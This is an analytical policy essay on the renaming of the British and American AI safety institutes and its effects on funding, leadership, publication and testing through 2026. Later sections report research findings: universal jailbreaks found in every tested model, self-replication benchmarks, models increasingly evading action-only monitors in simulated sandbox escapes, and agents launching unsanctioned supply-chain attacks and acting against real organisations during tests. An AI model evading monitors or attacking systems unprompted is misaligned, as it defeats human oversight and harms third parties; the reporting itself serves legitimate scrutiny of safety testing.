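Cruz's opening statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, is mostly about regulation. He contrasted American "entrepreneurial freedom" with a European model in which technocrats micromanage industry. He also accused AI companies of regulatory capture, in which established firms encourage rules that keep out competitors. He said they exaggerate the dangers of their own products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the resulting bureaucracy.

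Bias appears once, in a list of things this bureaucracy would supposedly prevent. The others are disinformation, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". Cruz called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and thought the exaggeration would make Arthur C. Clarke laugh.

Cruz's remarks complicate the survival argument. Safety advocates could give up work on bias without losing much, since it was never their main concern, but Cruz also mocked their main concern, loss of control. An institute that dropped bias and kept studying loss of control would have met one of his objections but continued the work he found most ridiculous.

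In the statement, however, Cruz accepted that Congress could guard against some AI risks now, and his first example was "cybersecurity vulnerabilities". A testing body that talked mainly about hacking would have been easier for him to accept than one that talked about extinction.

Elsewhere in the session he gave bias more weight. MeriTalk reported his complaint that NIST had counted misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the "extraordinary" risks of generative AI. But he also complained that Biden had asked NIST to guide the development of "standards by which to regulate AI". The institute had no power to regulate, but Cruz opposed it partly because he expected others to build regulation on its work. A narrower list of tests would not have removed that worry, since good tests for bioweapons are, if anything, a better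 basis for a law than vague tests for fairness.

The Republican platform combined two complaints about Biden's order, that it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". Dropping work on bias addresses the second complaint.

Republicans split over AI regulation in the summer of 2025, when Cruz tried to stop states from enforcing many of their own AI laws. After the plan collapsed, Cruz blamed, among others, left-wing groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI", according to PBS News. But Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators had also opposed it, as had Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor of the 2024 bill on the institute, who found problems in the compromise wording. These Republicans wanted to keep their states' laws, and presumably did not support "woke AI". Hostility to bias work was common in the party, but hostility to AI regulation was less consistent,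 and Cruz used objections to bias work to argue against regulation.

### What officials struck out in March 2025

After Trump took office, hostility to bias work became government policy. In early March 2025, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the outside organisations in the institute's consortium. The new text asked scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to a *Wired* report cited in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025). NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. Biometric Update described the change more strongly, as an instruction to remove all references to the three terms from the scientists' objectives. That would be a tighter restriction, because a group can keep studying fairness when the word is missing from a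 list of skills more easily than when it has to be removed from the group's objectives.

Outside pressure pushed in the same direction, and by this point work on bias was clearly a liability. On 7 March the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom requested the institute's Biden-era documents containing terms such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias" (ADF, 2025). The group was treating the institute as a possible censor, as Sestito had feared people would.

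But the administration crossed out "AI safety" along with "AI fairness", which it didn't need to do if it objected only to bias work. Officials may have disliked safety work as well, or "safety" may have picked up so many meanings that they read it as another word for moderating speech, as the Center for AI Policy had suggested. The second explanation fits slightly better, because two months later officials were considering a draft name that included "Safety". Either way, safety advocates had a reason to avoid the word that spring.

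The threat to the institute's existence in February came instead from planned cuts across NIST, an agency whose work is mostly unrelated to AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The institute would have faced these cuts even if it had never looked at bias.

### Votes in Congress since the renaming

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had wanted to rename the institute in 2024, has led the effort to make it permanent. In June 2026 he introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would put "security" in the American body's name for the first time. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House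 Science* (2026). The American Institute of Physics's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors.

This is the best evidence for the survival argument. Nobody on the committee objected as Cruz had two years earlier, and the chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, said he wanted more money for the center than the bill offered.

The House Science Committee also adopted by voice vote an amendment from the Democrat George Whitesides that would have the center assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. Safety advocates care a great deal about this subject, and many people who worry about loss of control think it would happen this way. Cruz had dismissed such fears as science fiction in 2024, but in 2026 the Republican-led committee addressed a version of them in a bill with "security"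 in its title.

The CREATE AI Act, which nobody had rebranded, provides a rough check on how much of this the renaming achieved. In 2024 it passed the Senate committee by 19 to 7. On the day of the vote on the center, a bill of the same name passed the House committee by 29 to 0. These are different committees in different chambers, so the comparison is weak evidence. Still, support for federal AI work seems to have been easier to find in 2026, whether or not a programme had changed its name.

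The institute's supporters in 2024 also look much like the center's supporters in 2026, with sponsors from both parties and backing from industry. OpenAI endorsed the Senate bill under the institute's old name, and by August 2026 it was asking policymakers for more money and support for the center, according to ABC News. That continuity fits Carson's explanation, that lawmakers and companies kept the center going, better than the idea that the new remit won over its opponents.

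Neither bill has become law. The American Institute of Physics lists no action on Obernolte's bill after the committee vote. The congressional calendar has delayed other, similar bills. Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu put together a broader package, which PYMNTS (2026) described as something of a placeholder until the next Congress meets in January. Several committees would have to vote on its parts, some of which could conflict with what the White House wants. In late August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he wanted to add language on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

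Safety advocates may also have to give up something they value more in exchange for a statute. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a framework that would make the center permanent and set safety provisions for frontier models. It would also override (preempt) many state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Because states can write binding rules and the center can't, an advocate who gets a permanent testing body in return for three years without those state laws could easily end up worse off, however many votes the testing body receives.

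### Ten million dollars

The budget is less encouraging than the votes. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal year 2026, about what the institute had in 2024. By then the center had more work, and the models it was supposed to test were more numerous and more capable.

Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation, and often provides less. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Babin had warned against authorising the center in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". The members wanted a bigger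 center but avoided a vote that week that would have shown how many of their colleagues agreed.

This is close to what Leicht would predict for a measure that costs so little. A request for the $100 million would test whether the political support holds.

### Senator Budd's letter

The day after the committee's vote, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He had read in the *Wall Street Journal* that the administration had ordered the center to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) asked the two officials to let the center continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish it. He sent copies to the treasury, commerce and homeland security secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American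 electronic spying and code-breaking.

A Republican was defending the center against a Republican White House, which shows stronger support than voting for a popular bill. If the survival argument is right, the reframing should have produced supporters like this.

Budd argued that published tests help American researchers and companies, and that the center had exposed security holes in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also mentioned foreign theft of American technology and hostile attempts to corrupt AI systems, but not loss of control, biological weapons, or any risk of catastrophe from an American model. Safety advocates can welcome the letter, but the center could satisfy it by publishing only on Chinese models.

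Budd also described an executive order on AI innovation and security, signed by Trump on 2 June, that may have harmed the center more than any argument about bias. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd's summary does not list the center among the agencies responsible for this work, but he suggested that the NSA and the center should work together.

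The people who thought a security remit would protect the center seem to have overlooked that a government that treats testing AI models as national security work may decide its national security agencies should do it. Those agencies have bigger budgets, more classified information and far more influence than the center, a small office in a standards agency. After making itself acceptable to people who cared about security, the center had to compete with the NSA for the job.

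According to ABC News, Congress "started asking" in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports. Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had already asked in June. Whether or not the White House answered, the center had not resumed publication by November.

### A center without a director

In April 2026 the center hired a director, and the administration dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, and other staff had left too. The Associated Press reported these details that month in an article that PBS News also published, as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

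The same report cites two former officials who said, on condition of anonymity, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. In 2024 Cruz had attacked the institute as "run by White House political officials". That was an exaggeration at the time, but two years later it fairly described what the center's critics feared.

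Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy in the public interest. That is harder to check when a reporting line is informal, because outsiders can't easily tell who asked for what.

It is reasonable to hope that closeness to Trump will bring the center prominence and money. The center has never had much of either, and a president can find $50 million more easily than a NIST laboratory can. So far, though, the White House has focused elsewhere. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In September, he had asked AI companies for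 "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the pact, although a well-regarded testing center would have been the obvious candidate to do it.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, also part of the White House, seems to hold at least some of the documents on the government's voluntary testing framework. In November it refused to release key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them and reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

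On 29 September Trump signed an order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The center had "AI" in its name, so it had to be renamed that autumn. The change was probably not a judgment on the center's work, favorable or unfavorable.

### The British institute gains an audience

The UK institute has fared much better. The Associated Press's ratio implies that its budget is roughly $80 million a year. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would therefore have given the American center slightly more than the UK institute receives, while his bill would leave it with about a quarter of the UK amount.

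The British government's autumn budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Not all of this money is for the institute, and the government could spend most of it on cyber defence without breaking any promise.

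| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| First year or so | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of; two dozen researchers by February 2024 | About $10 million; about a dozen staff |
| Autumn 2026 | Roughly $80 million a year, from the ratio in ABC News; over a hundred technical experts | $10 million a year |
| Promised or proposed | An unstated share of £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | $20 million a year from fiscal 2027, if Obernolte's bill becomes law and Congress appropriates the money |

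The figures aren't directly comparable, because "researchers" and "technical experts" may not be the same people, and a one-off sum for a taskforce isn't an annual budget. They also don't show how much of the growth in staff came after February 2025. The institute was already hiring quickly under its old name, and could have continued at the same pace without the new one.

The government has also listened to the institute's leaders. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.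 The government lost her full-time expertise at a busy time and had yet to choose a new adviser. But Leung stayed on in a senior role, and the prime minister publicly thanked her.

### From measures to a letter

On 12 October, British ministers announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Several give the institute work that safety advocates have long wanted a government to do. The institute was already evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government, and would now plan with the National Cyber Security Centre for serious incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would also explore changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to address "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", and would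 look at ways to identify and report near misses.

The wording is weak, since a promise to "explore" a change in a bill does not commit the government to making one. The Prime Minister's Office announced an amendment to the same bill seven weeks later, but it concerned a review of whether government services should come under the new rules, not loss of control. Even so, the press release that announced the institute's new name in 2025 did not mention loss of control, and by October 2026 ministers were raising it themselves in a document about national defences.

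On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who asked for the letter to be published the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

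Burnham responded at once, at least in words. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on AI safety. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. His office called all of this "AI safety", the term that Kyle had removed from the institute's name less than two years earlier.

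A body with "security" in its name told a prime minister that nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe, and the prime minister repeated it to Parliament. This is a clear case of influence on policy, which was one of the four things that safety advocates wanted from the institutes.

The institute did not get power over companies. Burnham only asked them to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute has been highly effective, citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found before models were released and the technical talent it has brought into government at lower pay than the private sector offers. But the paper also warns that the institute's way of working is under threat because it relies on the goodwill of the leading companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute*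 (Taylor, 2026) similarly describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. If ministers do regulate, companies may become more careful about what they voluntarily show a government body.

### Institutes that did not change their remit

There isn't much sign that the word "safety" put other governments off, as it should have if the word was the problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of which had British help. Their number comes from a British announcement about an international network of "AI safety institutes", so these governments signed up under the old label. This shows only that the label was no obstacle at the start. It doesn't show how well each body has done since, and a small institute can survive for years because nobody notices it.

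The European Union's AI Office, with its broader mandate, is a better comparison. Because a statute backs it, politicians who wanted to remove discrimination from its work would have to change the law, which would take a public fight and a vote. Kyle needed only a press release to drop bias from the UK institute's remit. Ethics groups therefore have reason to prefer a statute, and safety advocates might too, since a minister could remove loss of control from the remit just as easily.

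### One reframing and two outcomes

By the end of 2026, the British prime minister was reading out warnings from the UK institute, while the American institute, which had been reframed in much the same way, had a flat budget and no permanent director.

The reframing by itself neither built nor destroyed political support, since the American center did not prosper after it and the British institute did not wither. Something else must explain most of the difference between them.

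There are objections to this conclusion. Kyle put loss of control back into the British institute's remit within a fortnight, while Lutnick never mentioned it, so perhaps the British reframing worked because it was better. The British institute also already had several times as much money as the American one. With only two countries to compare, almost any difference between them could explain the different outcomes.

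But the timing is also evidence against the new name having increased support. British support became most visible in the autumn of 2026, some twenty months after the renaming and during a series of alarming events. Burnham spoke a few days after a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, and said AI tools had probably assisted the attackers. In the same months, American politicians saw AI agents break out of their makers' control. Members of Congress responded with proposals for more testing, much as in Britain, while the White House set up a task force under the intelligence director and appealed to companies to police themselves.

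The more likely explanation is who was in charge. A British prime minister with a majority can adopt an institute and fund it, and Burnham wanted to. In Washington, the center's supporters were in Congress, where bills move slowly, while the executive branch controlled the center and had other plans for its work. The danger came from the White House, not from the Republican lawmakers whom the center had to win over according to the survival argument. On the evidence of June 2026, it had largely won them over or had never lost them. They could vote for it unanimously in committee and still not stop the White House from taking over its staff.

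Some hope that closeness to Trump will bring the center money. The center and its British counterpart have both moved closer to the head of government. The British institute moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, although its website still carries the old address, and it now has money and attention. Its case suggests that closeness can help when the head of government wants to hear what the testers have found.

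## What the institutes tested and published after the change

If the focus argument is right, AISI did more work on weapons, hacking and loss of control after February 2025 than before. The fullest public record is its blog, where it announces papers, tests, tools and partnerships. AISI published 23 posts there in the twelve months before the renaming, 33 in the twelve months after it, and another 39 by late October 2026. A rough sorting by main subject gives these counts:

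| Main subject of the post | Feb 2024 to Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 to Feb 2026 | Feb to Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (weapons, hacking, crime) | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Effects on society | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Tests across several subjects, methods, tools, partnerships, news | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 39 |

Posts on loss of control and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) rose from two to seven in the first year under the new name, and then to eleven in about eight months. Meyer's early worry that the institute had stopped looking at AI "running amok" was wrong.

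The number of posts on misuse didn't rise in the first year. There were two, both about crime, including one about child sexual abuse images. The number rose to nine in 2026, and seven of those were about hacking.

Sorting a few posts differently would change the trend. The bottom row of the table includes three sets of test results from 2024 that each covered several dangers. If these and the one comparable post from 2025 were counted as misuse, misuse posts would fall from five in 2024 to three in 2025. The count also gives a staff member's essay on why he joined the same weight as two years of model tests. It also leaves out results that AISI kept private. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI wrote that it had so far "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". The count is therefore least reliable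 for bioweapons and hacking, where AISI has the most reason to keep results private.

### Did the new remit free anyone?

No title or summary on AISI's list mentions bias or discrimination, before or after February 2025. The institute's first published tests, run in April 2024, covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The founding paper included a promise to test for biased outputs, but the institute seems to have published little such testing even under its old name.

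This supports Kyle and Hogarth's claim of continuity and so weakens the focus argument. Growth is a simpler explanation for the extra work on loss of control. AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Less than a month after the renaming, AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In April 2025 it published a paper on evaluating control measures for AI agents and, at about the same time, RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers. Research like this takes months, so it almost certainly began before the renaming.

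The research agenda that followed in May 2025 was also broad. Its priorities included cyberattacks, human control of AI, societal disruption and AI's influence on people's opinions, with more emphasis on technical solutions, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. By November the institute was preparing to present ten papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on subjects from misuse safeguards to loss of control.

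AISI's director at the time said that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated" during the year (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*). "Accelerated" is easier to support than "sharpened", because posts on society rose from two to five that year and included research on persuasion and on productivity at work.

Only three of the 72 posts since the renaming are mainly about fraud or other crime, so the new work on crime did not crowd out everything else. Some of the criminal misuse team's work may be confidential, though, because the team works with the Home Office.

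### What two years of British tests found

In December 2025 AISI released its first public overview of results from tests of more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented the overview as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". Safety advocates had wanted a government to publish something like this since 2023.

The cyber tests grade tasks by the experience a human would need. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks (those needing less than a year's experience). Two years later, the best models completed half of them, and one model had completed a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also measured cyber tasks by the time a human expert would take. It estimated that the length of task a model had a 50% chance of completing unaided was doubling roughly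 every eight months or faster.

In biology, AISI had non-experts write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a feasible protocol is only a step towards producing a working virus, but AISI also checked some of the models' own protocols in a laboratory and found that they could be carried out. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

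The safeguard results are the most useful ones for policy. AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. They found one in every system they tested. This took ten minutes for one model, using a publicly known technique, and more than seven hours for another released six months later, which required a new technique. Both attacks were attempts to get help with biological misuse, which companies guard against best, and AISI often found it much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful requests.

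More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness, and AISI concluded that the effort a company puts into its defences matters far more. If so, the problem can't be expected to disappear as models improve, and governments have a reason to press companies that make little effort.

On loss of control, AISI tracked 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by the summer of 2025. They were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and it had not seen a model try, without prompting, to copy itself or deliberately underperform on a test.

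Some of these figures are now out of date. In December 2025 AISI wrote that frontier models still struggled with realistic attacks that require success at several stages. By the spring of 2026 it had tested two models that could complete one of its multi-step attack simulations, and the doubling time for cyber tasks had shortened to a few months. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

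The overview mostly did not name models, which is a large gap because a legislator who reads about the ten-minute jailbreak can't tell which company to call. AISI said it did not intend to compare specific developers. In late 2024, under its old name, the institute had published pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both jointly with its American counterpart. Its list shows no similar report on a named model's dangerous capabilities until it tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, though it did publish alignment tests of named Claude models in November 2025. Anyone who wanted findings to use against a particular company therefore had little to work with in the year after the renaming and much more after that.

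### Money for alignment and a warning about monitoring

In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, with total funding of £27 million, some of it from outside partners. Its systemic safety grants, which deal with AI's broader effects on society, went to 20 projects and would have cost no more than £4 million at the advertised maximum of £200,000 each. Alignment is central to safety advocates' concerns, and a body named for security gave it far more money than it gave to systemic safety.

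AISI's most worrying results concern oversight. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a task, and developers commonly use a second model to monitor it. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and tries to block anything harmful. In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, which explained how this monitoring might stop working as models improved. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

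AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The paper warns that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The researchers could only have found this trend by testing a series of models before release, so the finding is a direct benefit of the access that safety advocates wanted governments to have.

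In August 2026 AISI also disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and added live monitoring, then resumed most of its testing around the end of September. In October AISI published a study of why the model, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack without being asked to. AISI made this information public even though it could have cited security as a reason to withhold it.

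### More than forty American evaluations

The American center has published much less, though it seems to have tested a good deal. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release and study them afterwards. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI also continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The center therefore had access to models from five leading developers, up from the two the institute had announced in 2024.

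By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. This access is valuable because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

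The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST didn't say how many came before June 2025, which models they covered or what most of them found. But it does show that the center survived as a working laboratory, which many people doubted in February 2025.

The center chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, through which experts from across the government join the tests. The Biden administration set it up in November 2024, with the Pentagon, the NSA and ten national laboratories among the first members. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects, which include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

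The American institute already did much of its testing for national security while it still had "safety" in its name, and Lutnick kept the structure for that testing. But loss of control isn't on the taskforce's list, and that omission also predates the renaming. The list ends with "and more", so the taskforce may have covered it anyway.

Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that in early 2026 the center also launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, asked for comments on good practice in automated benchmark tests, and joined the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of testing models without exposing confidential data. This is ordinary work for a standards agency, and secure agents would help with both misuse and loss of control.

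### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that Budd described in his letter, created a second testing system. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on a new category, the "covered frontier model". A model qualifies solely on its "advanced cyber capabilities".

The agencies that Budd named, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), consult White House officials and NIST as they build the classified benchmark and work out how capable a model must be to count as covered. A developer can then ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps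 choose those partners.

The NSA's director decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon. NIST is not on this second list. Although its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, it is entitled to a say only in how the benchmark works, not in the decision about each model.

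Developers and researchers see the results only "as appropriate", and nothing in the order requires anyone to report them to Congress or the public.

Developers can refuse to take part, and Trump explicitly ruled out using the testing provisions to create a licensing system. He held back an earlier draft, which gave the government 90 days, over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The center asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers had finished, or if they and the developer disagreed about a fix. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently go ahead.

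In practice the government had a stronger tool in export controls. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Companies will remember this when officials invite them to volunteer. The first real American restriction on a frontier model thus came from an export office rather than from either testing system.

### The center stops publishing

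The *Wall Street Journal* report that prompted Budd's letter appeared on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, those officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to whom Budd addressed his letter.

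Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. Others worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both explanations for the pause could be true, and both make it look less like a judgment on the quality of the center's reports. The center was expected to keep testing models internally and sharing results within the government.

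Cairncross may already have been one of the center's managers when he told it to stop publishing. Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios to manage the center jointly about six months before October, according to an account by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

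The framework was ready by the deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official confirmed this and said talks on the next steps were under way. But the White House didn't publish the framework, and in November it was still withholding key documents from the Protect Democracy Project.

ABC News reported that the center had not resumed its reports by November. If officials had needed to pause publication only while they built the new system, the reports might have resumed in August. One joint result, about a Chinese model, appeared on the British institute's blog in July, so the American public learned about some of its own government's testing from the British institute.

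The center had never promised to publish its findings. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center published out of habit, so officials could end the practice with an instruction. For safety advocates, this is the clearest American loss on any of the four counts, because access and expertise partly survived while the findings were no longer made public.

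### How much secrecy does a cyber test need?

Some secrecy is easy to defend. A detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid would also show readers how to break into one. A developer that had the questions could train its model to score well or badly on them. And companies would be less willing to hand over unreleased models without safeguards if they expected the results to be published. British testers withhold the details of their high-risk tasks for at least the first of these reasons, to prevent misuse.

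But AISI publishes its scores while keeping the tasks secret. It has released assessments of what Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can do in cyberattacks, naming both models. The American government could do the same and keep its benchmark classified. To justify hiding the results as well, it would need a further argument, perhaps that criminals could use bad scores to choose a model. That argument is reasonable for a few days or weeks while a developer fixes the problem, but much weaker once the model has been on sale for months and criminals can try it themselves.

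Secrecy also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu argued that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside party with technical expertise can catch a mistake. In October there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no public criteria for trusted partners. Without those criteria, a company that the government turned down could not tell why.

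Under Liu's remedy, the benchmark would stay classified, and the Pentagon would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The drawback is that this would add a step to a process that has only 30 days.

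This seems right about errors in the NSA's measurements, which a second laboratory could catch. But that laboratory could not tell the public that a company had released a dangerous model anyway, which is when publication matters most to a safety advocate.

It is also somewhat unclear who would do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials by June, and the Brennan Center argued that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on risks from AI.

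### From weapons to hacking

After the American government adopted the language of security, it continued to cover most catastrophic risks up to May 2026, except loss of control.

The order narrowed the scope further. Its definition of a covered frontier model excludes a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety towards protecting AI systems from external threats. It also warns of gaps if officials draw the criteria narrowly or major developers decline to take part.

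A high cyber threshold would probably still catch the models that are best at biology, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together. Hacking skill also matters for loss of control, since a model would have to get past a computer's defences to escape from it. During the 30 days the government has a model, the center is free to test it for other dangers too.

The reply is weaker for specialised systems. In October AISI published two studies of biological AI tools, one on open protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous data out of the training set. A protein model can't hack anything, so a cyber threshold would never cover it, however dangerous it was.

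The American text from that month that comes closest to addressing loss of control is a national security memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order. It requires the AI systems that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement applies to the government's own use of AI and does not commit anyone to testing whether commercial models might escape their developers' control.

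The US center may well be testing for biological risk now under its existing agreements. But the work backed by a presidential order concerns hacking, and since June nobody outside the government has been able to check on the center's other work.

### A retreat from verification?

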